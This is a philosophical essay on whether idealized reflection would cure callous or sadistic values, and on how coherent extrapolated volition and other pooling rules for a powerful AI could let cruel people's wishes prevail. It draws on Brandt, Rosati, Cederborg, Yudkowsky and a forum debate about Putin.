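Someone who reflected ideally would learn facts, hear arguments and imagine other people's lives, and might choose to alter himself. This process could affect a callous man and a sadist differently. Dan, who expected not to miss his parents, seems to lack concern for others, which reflection would have to create. Victor, who wants to torture a stranger because it would hurt him, also has a desire that reflection would have to remove or outweigh.

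### Correcting false beliefs

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and losing that desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A lot of cruelty depends on mistakes of this kind. Someone who wants to hurt his neighbour because he thinks the neighbour poisoned his dog may stop wanting to when he learns that the dog ate rat poison in a barn.

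But the man in Loeb's example presumably still wants the accused to hang. The new information has redirected his wish without making him any gentler. If Victor has chosen a woman because he thinks she cheated him, learning the truth may lead him to spare her, but he may then look for someone else.

Correcting a callous person's mistakes about what other people feel, such as the rapist's mistake about fear, would help only if he already had some slight wish not to hurt people and his ignorance had kept that wish from having any effect.

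A sadist may have nothing to learn about his victim's pain, since he has to recognise it to enjoy it. He is more likely to be wrong about himself. If Victor expects torture to leave him contented, Chester's finding that sadistic people feel worse afterwards may deter him, unless making the stranger suffer matters more to him than his own mood.

Learning the truth can also remove a restraint. Suppose a man would love to torture people but holds back only because he expects God to punish him. If there is no God, full information would take away his reason for holding back.

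### Hearing more arguments

A moral argument usually starts from something the listener already accepts. A man who loves his sister and despises foreigners can be asked why a foreigner's grief should matter less than hers, and he may find he has no answer. Dan could easily follow the same argument and agree that his sister and the foreigner are alike, because he does not care what happens to either.

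Arguments about his own interests would probably affect him more. He might become honest because liars lose their friends and business partners, and he could keep this up for years. But his honesty would depend on the penalty, and he would have no reason to be honest with anyone who could never find him out.

Arguments can at least take away a sadist's excuses. Many cruel people say their victims deserve it. If Victor needs to believe this to live with himself, a good argument against it would trouble him and might stop him. If he doesn't need to believe it, losing the excuse won't trouble him.

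### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

A smoker may know the statistics on lung cancer and still not think of them when he reaches for a cigarette. Richard Brandt thought that such facts could change our desires if we brought them to mind vividly, at the right moment, and often enough. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy and made it central to his theory in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979).

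Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that, during the process, nobody may use their prestige to influence the person, praise or condemn his desires, reward or punish him, or put him into an artificial state such as relaxation. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the result. He calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. He then proposed that we could replace talk about what is good with talk about what people rationally desire.

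The treatment works best on desires that a person picked up by accident. Suppose some older boys with a particular accent tormented a child, and he grew up wanting anyone who spoke like them to suffer. Each time he feels this wish, he pictures the few boys who hurt him and then the many people with the same accent who never did. After enough repetitions he may stop connecting the accent with the cruelty.

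Dan's indifference does not seem to come from a mistaken association, so cognitive psychotherapy may have nothing to undo. But Brandt allowed that it could also produce new desires. If picturing a stranger's pain made Dan even slightly uncomfortable, repetition might in time lead him to want to prevent it. Harma Meffert's brain-scanning experiment gives some reason to hope that deliberate effort would make a difference to people like him. But if he felt nothing at first, it is hard to see why repetition would change that.

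Reflection might strengthen a sadist's desire to hurt someone. It would require him to picture his victim's agony vividly and repeatedly, which he already does for pleasure, so each repetition would reward the desire it was supposed to test.

Brandt accepted that some desires would survive reflection because people had learned them so firmly in early childhood, and that his definition made these desires rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because it means that a man who cannot stop drinking, although he has lost his family, job and friends, may have a perfectly rational desire to drink. Sadism that took hold early enough would be rational for the same reason.

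Sennett suggests instead that a desire is irrational if the facts would weaken it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and neither if they would not affect it. This seems a better description of the drinker. It does not help with a sadist who enjoys the facts, because vivid exposure to them would strengthen his desire, which would therefore also count as rational under Sennett's scheme.

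Adrian Piper makes a more basic objection in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. She argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation, so his test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational ones. Brandt also claims that people who had been through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code, but Piper thinks they would choose it mainly because they were benevolent to begin with. If she is right, the therapy gives us no reason to expect Dan to choose the same code.

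### If the procedure supplies the empathy

A theorist might answer that Dan has not really imagined another person's pain until he feels some of it himself. On this view, someone unmoved by suffering is not yet fully informed about it, and an ideal procedure would have to supply what they lack.

Rosati's (1995) criticism of ideal adviser theories of a person's good, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a problem for this answer. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her ideal adviser has to empathise with them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what her empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself who loves chocolate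 would.

This leaves the theorist with a dilemma about Dan. If the procedure gives him only knowledge, he may stay just as callous. If it also gives him sympathy, he will probably become kinder, but it is no longer clear that his new wishes show what *he* values, since replacing him with a kinder person might have produced the same result.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that Rosati was unsure how strong this objection is. She did not think that the adviser had to be the same person in the ordinary sense. It might be enough if the adviser's point of view addressed the concerns that made us want better information. A man who suspects that he is missing something in his friendships has such a concern, and he could reasonably listen to a more empathetic version of himself. Dan may not have this concern, since he noticed at the funeral that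 he was missing something and then went to sleep.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates him. Some callous people may admire kindness and wish they had more of it. For them, the empathetic adviser expresses an ideal they already hold. This is a good reply for people like Yudkowsky's Fred, who wanted to be rid of his hatred, but not for someone who thinks sympathy is a weakness.

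Norlin points out that a theorist could define full information as only what the particular person is capable of knowing. That would keep the verdict Dan's own. But if Dan cannot know what grief is like, his adviser would not know either, and would probably give callous advice.

One of Shemmer's examples sharpens the dilemma. A man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but do not require, and now wants him to follow. The man can reasonably decline. If the facts about suffering likewise permit a person either to care or not to care, then Dan's kinder self is in the same position as the converted self, and Dan can decline too. To avoid this, a theorist has to show that the facts require Dan to care, which the Kantians and the realists were trying to show without appealing to vivid imagination.

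Vivid imagination could also make kind people worse. An adviser who must know every possible life from the inside has to know what it is like to enjoy torturing someone. Shemmer notes Rosati's worry that becoming fully informed changes a personality so much that we cannot rule out repugnant new traits. If imagining the stranger's terror could give Victor some sympathy, imagining Victor's delight might give Anna a taste for cruelty. A theorist who wants only the first effect needs a reason other than a preference for kindness.

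Norlin describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and one of "resolute obtuseness". Rosati doubts that a single adviser could fully appreciate lives this different, because only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either one, and an adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a character from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. Still, if we cannot imagine him, we have little basis for predicting that he would choose sympathy.

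### Choosing to change

Perhaps the procedure should add empathy only if the person wants it. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) lists many ways a theorist might idealise someone. These include giving him all the relevant information, letting him imagine it vividly, removing attitudes he does not endorse, and adding as much intelligence, willpower, empathy or any other trait as he desires.

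Different choices from this list could give different results for the same man. Information alone might leave Dan callous. If the procedure also gave him the traits he wished for, he might become kind because he wanted warmth to ease his loneliness, or colder because he thought his few remaining attachments were holding him back. Carlsmith concludes that a person has to decide to some extent who to be, and cannot settle what to value merely by trying to match the self he would become. There are many such selves, and none of them determines what he should value unless he lets it.

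The order of the changes may also matter. Imagine a man who hates a rival family because he believes they murdered his father, who in fact died of a stroke. Reflection will give him both the truth and the power to rewrite his own desires. If he learns the truth first, his hatred will probably fade. If he gets the power first, he may make his hatred permanent out of loyalty to his father, and then be unable to stop hating the family when he learns about the stroke.

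He hates the family only for what he thinks they did, so by his own standards he would be making a mistake if he fixed his hatred in place before checking whether they did it. This is a good reason for a theorist to put knowledge before self-alteration. But that order prevents the mistake only for people whose cruelty depends on a false belief. If Victor values other people's suffering for its own sake, he can learn everything, see that sympathy would lead him to give up what he values, and refuse to acquire it. For much the same reason, most of us would refuse a pill that made murder seem right.

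A person who lacks empathy and is undecided about acquiring it could try having it for a week. But his answer may depend on when we ask him. He may want to keep empathy while he still feels sympathy for people, but not want it back once it has worn off. Neither answer is obviously more reflective, so a theorist who picks the first because it is kinder has assumed in advance what reflection should conclude.

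### Attempts to treat psychopaths

Some psychopaths have received treatment, though it was nothing like idealised reflection. In 1992 Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier evaluated a programme that a maximum-security hospital in Ontario had run in the late 1960s and 1970s. Patients spent many hours a week in intense group therapy, which they largely ran themselves. Over an average follow-up of about ten years, 77 per cent of the psychopaths who had been in the programme committed another violent offence, compared with 55 per cent of similar men who had not. Among the other offenders, treatment was associated with less violence, with 22 per cent of treated men committing another violent offence, compared with 39 per cent of untreated men.

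The researchers suggested that the psychopaths had learned more about other people's feelings and used it to manipulate them. If so, they are a real example of people who came to understand others better without caring about them more. But the programme was coercive and strange, and its staff gave some patients drugs such as LSD, so its failure may show little about treatment in general. In a 2020 review, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths found little support for the common belief that psychopaths are untreatable.

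The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin has had more encouraging results with teenagers. Its staff try to break the cycle in which a boy defies the institution, receives a harsher punishment and becomes more defiant, and they reward good behaviour often and quickly. Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) compared 56 young offenders with high psychopathy scores who went there with 85 who went to ordinary institutions. Over the next two years, those from the ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence. The boys were not randomly assigned, although the researchers tried to correct for differences between the groups.

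The results from Mendota suggest that callous behaviour can change, at least in the young. They are weaker evidence that values can change, because a boy may stop attacking people without coming to care about them. Mendota also relied mainly on rewards, which Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy does not allow.

Psychologists have done less to find out whether callous people want to be different. Joanna Lamkin and colleagues (2018) found that people tend to dislike an unpleasant personality trait less if they have it themselves, which suggests that callous people may be less inclined to change. Nathan Hudson (2023) found, in *Lighten the darkness*, that exercises meant to make people more agreeable also lowered their scores for psychopathy and related traits. But his participants were not dangerous offenders, and a person who does the exercises is already cooperating. The most useful evidence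 would come from callous people who understood how empathy would change them and had no incentive, such as parole, to say they wanted it. No study of this kind seems to exist.

### A ruler with nothing to fear

A person may also be cruel because he is frightened or has rivals, and ideal conditions could remove both. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, relied heavily on this possibility in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), an essay that started a long argument on the forum. Habryka asks what Putin would do if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to fight to keep power, and could make himself wiser and learn any fact he liked. He uses "CEV" loosely, since he extrapolates only one man's wishes.

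Habryka claims that almost any human being, including a ruthless dictator, would probably want a world full of flourishing people, which would be far better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. He allows that human beings might diverge a great deal, and he does not argue that every mind would end up good. In his view, a ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to pay off cronies and crush rivals whether he likes it or not. Putin, for example, probably does not enjoy faking elections. He has friends and presumably people he loves, and although he may love being admired, that does not require his admirers to suffer.

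This is fairly convincing about callousness. A callous ruler hurts people who are in his way, and fewer people would be in his way if he had no rivals. But he would also need people less. One commenter pointed out that even today's dictators need a population well enough to work, while a ruler whose machines did everything could let people starve. Habryka generally answers worries about indifference by saying that a ruler who did not care about some group would have no reason to create more of them. That may be true, but it does not protect the people who already exist.

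The argument is less convincing about sadism, because fear may have been holding the sadist back. Kaj Sotala observed that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others, and that their ideal worlds might contain groups of people who exist to suffer. A religious zealot might even still want a hell after he stopped believing in God, because he had come to think that a just world should have one.

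Several people tried to work out what a powerful sadist really wants. One suggested that he wants the feeling of power, and would be satisfied if he could have it without a victim. Another objected that this makes every desire look like a wish for enjoyment. The first then distinguished things we would stop wanting if they gave us no pleasure, such as watching films, from things we would want anyway, such as looking after our children. He thought lording it over people belonged in the first group, but added that he would not bet the fate of the world on it. The same distinction separates an ordinary sadist from Caligula, who would turn down the drug.

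Habryka also argues that hatred tends to be limited in scale. A ruler who hates a man called Bob might torture him for ever, but everyone else could still flourish. To outweigh all that good, the ruler would have to create enormous numbers of new people to torture, and few people would want to. Sotala replied that a ruler with an obsessive hatred of Bob would be furious that Bob was not suffering more, however much he suffered, and might start making copies of him.

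Habryka answered that this sounded like a compulsion, which a person would be glad to lose after thinking about it. Sotala agreed that some people would, but said that others would notice that Bob would suffer less if they stopped hating him, and would make sure to reflect only in ways that preserved the hatred. Habryka's reply is plausible for someone who experiences his hatred as an affliction, but Sotala was describing someone who experiences it as justice, and reflection gives that person no obvious reason to see it differently.

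The most direct challenge came from a commenter who thought that people who enjoy torture would find as much beauty and variety in it as others find in art. One victim would therefore not satisfy them, just as the paintings that already exist would not satisfy an art lover. Habryka accepted that his argument about scale does not work against such people, but thought they were extremely rare, even among dictators. He put the chance that Putin is one of them at about 3 per cent.

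That figure is a guess, as are the others he gave. He was more than 90 per cent confident that Putin would not turn out to want victims to terrorise on a scale that mattered, and he placed Putin at roughly the 90th percentile for evil, on a scale he admitted making up. He argued that winning power selects mainly for competence, and that people everywhere exaggerate how wicked foreign leaders are. Critics answered that competence and wickedness are hard to separate in a dictatorship. They said that the paranoia that helped Stalin stop plots was part of his character, and that a man who has been ruthless for decades may have come to value ruthlessness for itself.

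The two sides also disagreed about how much a small risk matters. Ruthenis thought human extinction would be better than Putin controlling such an AI. Another critic would rather have no future than a paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible. Someone with that view could accept all of Habryka's guesses and still reject his conclusion.

One commenter complained that nobody had specified the extrapolation precisely enough to say what anyone would want at the end of it, and that a badly designed procedure might drive a person mad. Habryka replied that this was no reason to expect Putin in particular to turn out badly. That is a fair reply to the commenter, but if Carlsmith is right that different procedures can give the same person different values, nobody can confidently predict how Putin would turn out without a description of both him and the procedure.

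### Whether he would reflect at all

Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, thought Putin would probably never reflect. Even with an obedient superintelligent adviser, he might not change his mind about anything important. People dislike changing their minds about such things, and they may not listen to an adviser who says their convictions are wrong or they have behaved badly.

Habryka found it hard to believe that Putin would stay the same. He argued that Putin understands the value of intelligence and information and, if he did not have to die, would have centuries to improve himself as slowly as he liked. Putin would almost have to try to stay the same for that long. A commenter replied that Putin could become much cleverer without ever examining his values, and that he might well try to stay the same, because someone who wants something now has a reason to make sure they still want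 it later.

This is a strong objection to trusting such a ruler with the future. It is a weaker objection to a theory of what is right, because the theory depends on what he would want *if* he reflected, whether or not he ever does. His unwillingness to change might still matter, though, if the theory lets each person decide what counts as an improvement to himself. Theorists have good reason to allow this, since it keeps the result from being somebody else's values. But a man who rejected every change that might make him kinder would be as cruel after the procedure as before it.

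## What happens when cruel people's values are pooled with everyone else's

If Victor wants to torture a stranger, a pooled version counts his wish alongside the stranger's wish to be left alone and the wishes of everyone the torture would horrify. Victor would presumably lose, but the result depends on how the theory combines conflicting wishes and whether it counts his victims.

### Acting only where wishes agree

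Under CEV, the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. As Yudkowsky described it in 2004, coherence rises as more people want something and falls as more oppose it, and strong, settled wishes count for more than weak or confused ones. If 60 per cent of humanity had a mild, muddled preference for something, 10 per cent with a strong, clear preference against it might be able to block it.

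He also wanted it to take less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want the AI to torment the other 99 per cent. The 99 per cent object strongly and without confusion, so the AI leaves them alone. Stopping Victor from torturing someone himself would require the AI to act, which takes more agreement. But hardly anyone wants to be tortured, so there should be enough agreement for that too.

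Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky reconsidered. If the procedure always required compromise, people could hardly ever replace it with a better one, since they would have to compromise on the replacement too. He decided that people who agreed in large enough numbers might need to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. This would make it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes, but minorities would be less secure, because a large, united majority could remove the rules that protected them.

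### Why strength matters

Arbital gives an example of how weighting preferences by their strength can protect victims. In a world with a superintelligence, most people would probably get little out of hurting animals, so a small number of vegans who cared a great deal could prevent it without having to seize control of the AI.

In a group of 100 people deciding whether to allow a cruel practice, ten might each put 12 units of influence into stopping it, while the other 90 each put 1 unit into keeping it. The ten would win by 120 to 90. They would win by the same margin if they were determined sadists who wanted the practice and the other 90 only mildly disliked it, because the rule doesn't discount a wish for being cruel. In Erin Buckels's experiment, sadistic people were willing to do boring work for the chance to hurt someone, so some sadists may well want such a practice strongly.

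If the victims are among the 100, they will presumably use all their influence to stop it, and the sadists will probably lose. Animals have no influence of their own under CEV, and neither do artificial minds that nobody has created yet, so their safety depends on how much people care about them.

### Bargaining as if a lottery would decide

Arbital suggests settling conflicts in an imaginary parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally proposed the idea for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory has delegates, who bargain over what the person should do. In CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. They have to bargain as though one vote, picked by lottery, would decide everything, although no lottery takes place. This gives a majority a reason to make concessions to a minority, whose vote might be the one picked.

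Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the lottery also gives great power to people who want to hurt others. He imagined a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and restated it with numbers in a note he added to Arbital the same year.

Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and 99 per cent would create a good world. For an ordinary person, the good world is worth 1, hell is worth −100, and nothing at all is worth 0. The expected value of letting a lottery choose the ruler is then

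0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

The majority's delegates would therefore accept any guaranteed outcome worth more than −0.01. They would even accept an outcome worth 0, in which the 1 per cent agree not to hurt anyone in return for all the world's resources and so, in Yudkowsky's words, "steal the entire future".

The result is sensitive to the numbers.

| Share of people who would create hell | Value of hell to everyone else | Expected value of the lottery to everyone else |
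|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −50 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 100 | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | −1,000 | −9.01 |
| 1 in a million | −100 million | about −99 |

If the cruel are 1 per cent of the population, the majority would give up everything only if hell were more than 99 times as bad as the good world is good. That ratio is not outlandish, since many people would refuse a day of the worst torture even for 100 very good days. The last row shows that a much smaller group could do even better if it wanted something terrible enough.

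The cruel people must also be sincere. Someone who only pretended to want hell would gain nothing, because his delegate represents what he really wants. They must also want something that the majority can offer. Caligula has no use for resources that he can't use to hurt people. Neither do Cederborg's fanatics, but they would accept a guaranteed lesser punishment for the heretics in place of a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI could think of something far worse. In the third row of the table, the majority would agree to a guaranteed outcome worth −9.

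Fanatics of this kind need not be psychopaths, and they may be more common than people like Caligula. In a pilot survey by David Althaus, 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and reflection might change many of these participants' minds, but the calculation holds even if only a few would still agree.

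The lottery is the most important assumption. If the AI simply did nothing when the delegates failed to agree, the fanatics could not use the prospect of hell as leverage. Yudkowsky concluded that the bargaining should not start from a lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not clever enough to build CEV.

### Cederborg on other pooling rules

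Without the lottery, a majority has no reason to bargain. Cederborg examined several other rules in 2025 and argued that each fails in a different way.

Under some voting rules, an option wins if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be quite nice if the other 49 per cent suffered. The 51 per cent would get what they want, however little they care about it. In ordinary politics, the majority would probably decide that the cruelty wasn't worth a civil war, but nobody could fight back against a superintelligence that enforced the vote.

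Another rule scales each person's preference scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, and then adds everyone's scores together. With a million options and a variance of 1, an ordinary person who thinks half the options are good and half bad scores the good ones 2 units above the bad ones. A fanatic who wants exactly one option, and thinks all the others equally worthless, has scores that hardly vary before scaling, so scaling puts his favourite about 1,000 units above the rest. He can then outvote nearly 500 people who think it is bad. His advantage grows with the square root of the number of options, and a superintelligence would have so many options that he could outvote billions of people.

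One could instead forbid any change that leaves someone worse off by his own standards. This rules out torture, since the victims would object. But among billions of people, somebody may think a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world run by one that spares them is worse than a world without one. His objection would block any AI that spares heretics. One of Cederborg's critics put the chance of such a deadlock at only about 20 per cent, because reflection might change the objector's mind, or the delegates might find a way to satisfy him.

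Cederborg thinks these failures all happen because the AI adopts other people's wishes about what should happen to a person and gives her almost no control over which ones. In his 2023 post he proposed that the AI should ignore any wish about a person unless it shows concern for her well-being or she approves of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore a fanatic's wish to see her burn, however strong it was.

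This would remove most of the fanatics' bargaining power. It may be hard to settle what counts as concern, since an inquisitor may believe he is torturing a heretic to save her soul, but Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading would exclude this. A bigger problem is that the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI is combining. If Victor wanted to create new minds to torture them, the rule would not give those minds any protection of their own.

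Cederborg's rule also changes what kind of theory this is. He imagines a man who likes cracking his knuckles, while everyone else would prefer him to stop liking it. An AI that did what the group wanted would alter him, but under Cederborg's rule it would leave him alone. He concludes that we should not build an AI that simply does what a group wants. Yudkowsky drew the much narrower conclusion that the lottery was a mistake. Cederborg's examples show that a pooling rule can sound fair and still let cruel people get their way, though they don't show that every possible rule would fail.

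### If most people are callous

A callous majority could win without any unusual bargaining power. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people cared about being nice. The others might vote to let anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, even though they would not vote for a hell in which they themselves suffered. This would not harm the voters, and the victims would not yet exist to vote against it.

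Arbital describes a similar case, the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90 per cent of people would, after any reasonable extrapolation, allow people to own and mistreat artificial people, as long as they themselves were among the owners. They would enjoy being god-emperors so much that the other 10 per cent could not outweigh them, even by putting all their influence into this one question. In this scenario, the people building the AI belong to the 10 per cent. They wanted to be fair to everyone, but now they also have to consider fairness to the artificial people.

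In 2004 Yudkowsky had refused to alter the procedure to prevent this. He wrote that anyone who tampered with CEV to make it come out right "may as well abandon that solution entirely". The programmers could have an off switch but not a steering wheel. They might, for example, appoint a Last Judge to look at the outcome and say only yes or no. Arbital later offered a remedy in stages:

1. The AI combines the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive, ignoring any worries they have about the check that follows.
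2. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They can say only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If it is not, the AI goes ahead.
3. If they reject it, the AI combines everyone's wishes again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would disregard other people's wishes and welfare.
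4. The contributors give a yes or no to this fallback as well. If they say no, the AI shuts down.

The contributors cannot edit the result, so they have less opportunity to take over the world while claiming to improve it.

### Could those left out complain?

According to Arbital, the fallback has a kind of poetic justice. Suppose Victor demands a say, although he would have ignored everyone else's wishes if he had been in charge. The programmers can ask him why they shouldn't leave him out if it is all right to act without regard for others. Arbital concludes that he would have "no coherent interpersonal grounds" for rebuking them.

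This answers a complaint based on Victor's own principles. A thief who sees nothing wrong with theft can't object on moral grounds when someone steals his loot. But Victor could appeal to the programmers' principles, as an atheist can point out that a priest has broken his vows. The programmers said that nobody has a special right to decide humanity's future, and now they are deciding who has a say in it. Their best answer is that they tried including him first, and that fairness never required them to let him use their work to hurt people. That is a good answer, but it relies on a view about what fairness requires, not on any inconsistency in Victor.

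The fallback also judges people by what they would do with unchecked power. A man who has lived decently, and would never have ruled anyone, could lose his say because he would have abused such power. The dispute over what Putin would want on reflection shows how difficult such predictions are, even for a well-known ruler. And if 90 per cent of people really were callous in this way, the fallback would discard so much of what they wanted that it would be hard to call the result humanity's wish.

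Two features make this less harsh. The AI may leave out only part of a person's decision-making, so a man who cared only about his family might keep some say. And someone who loses his say still has some protection, because the remaining wishes come from people who care about others, probably including him.

The fallback may also miss some of the people it is most important to exclude. It would exclude Victor, who has no regard for a stranger's welfare. But one of Cederborg's fanatics might consult everyone, worry sincerely about their souls, and still conclude that heretics must be burned. Arbital's test is for a lack of concern for others, whereas the fanatic's problem is his view of what concern requires.

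### Does the fallback assume the answer?

The fallback gives a say only to people who care about others, and that restriction is a moral judgment. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered a procedure that extrapolated people's compassion but not their hatred, and he asked "whence came your decision that compassion was positive". He wanted the AI to find that judgment in human beings rather than take it from the programmers, but the fallback takes at least part of it from the programmers. It therefore faces the ideal observer theorist's dilemma about whether to build kindness into the judge.

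Relying on a moral judgment would be a serious fault in a definition of rightness, but it matters less in a plan for an AI. Giving everyone an equal say in CEV was already a moral judgment. People choosing what a powerful machine should do may openly assume that cruelty is bad, just as the founders of a hospital may assume that health is good. But they can't then tell the callous 90 per cent that the machine is only carrying out what humanity wants.

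Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, partly because there are "sociopaths and sadists in our ranks". One alternative would be to give the AI a moral aim directly, such as benefiting all sentient beings, so that no vote could make cruelty acceptable. But they say the question of which moral aim would be correct is difficult and disputed. Yudkowsky had the same worry about writing a bill of rights into CEV, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

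### The case for including everyone

Yudkowsky's main argument for including everyone is that programmers are ordinary people with no special claim to decide the future. They may also be mistaken in ways they cannot see. He asks what advice we would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. We would not want them to leave out everybody they considered wicked. They would want the same from us, so the only advice both sides could accept is to include the whole world.

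A strong argument against letting programmers choose whom to exclude is that other people could use the same power with a different idea of wickedness. A medical test would not necessarily prevent this. Soviet psychiatrists, for example, diagnosed political dissidents with schizophrenia. Excluding everyone with a high psychopathy score would also shut out many people who don't want to make anyone suffer, while letting in fanatics with ordinary scores.

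Including everyone may also give people less reason to fight over the AI. Arbital gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into a machine, but both might agree to let the machine work out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, people who want different futures might agree on a procedure before they know its result, though someone who expects the procedure to leave him out has no reason to accept it.

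Arbital would include the values of small children and of tribes who have never heard of AI, mainly out of fairness to them, even though they could not cause trouble if they were left out. It would not include animals or the dead at the start, but people who care about them could use their own influence on their behalf.

A reader commenting on Arbital doubted that giving every living person an equal say was such an obvious choice. A rich woman might want influence to match what people have now, and a mother of many children might want to count future generations. The reader pointed out that an equal say would greatly reduce the influence of many investors, researchers and regulators, who might then oppose the project. If the aim is to avoid conflict, giving each person enough influence that he has no reason to fight would be more natural.

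That would bring peace, but it would give the most influence to the people who could do the most damage, and some of them may be cruel.

### Cruel people in power

Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent people are most dangerous when they gain power. They define malevolent people as having strong psychopathic, sadistic, narcissistic or manipulative traits, and their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Advanced technology could let such a ruler do far more harm than any of these men did. They recommended, among other measures, research into tests for malevolence that people cannot fake.

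If everyone has an equal say, a malevolent dictator has one share in about eight billion, and the rest of humanity can easily outweigh him unless the rule for combining wishes is bad. If influence depends on bargaining power, he has much more of it. If he controls the AI, he doesn't need to consult anyone. Equal pooling is therefore good protection against cruel rulers, but only if someone else can insist on it.

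Their concern also applies to the people building the AI. Arbital's staged remedy relies on the contributors to recognise a horrible outcome, and gives the most weight to those who contributed most. If a malevolent person had paid for most of the project, he might approve a cruel result or reject a kind one. He could only say yes or no, so he could not write his own wishes into the result. But this limit would protect people only while the other contributors could stop him from changing the procedure.
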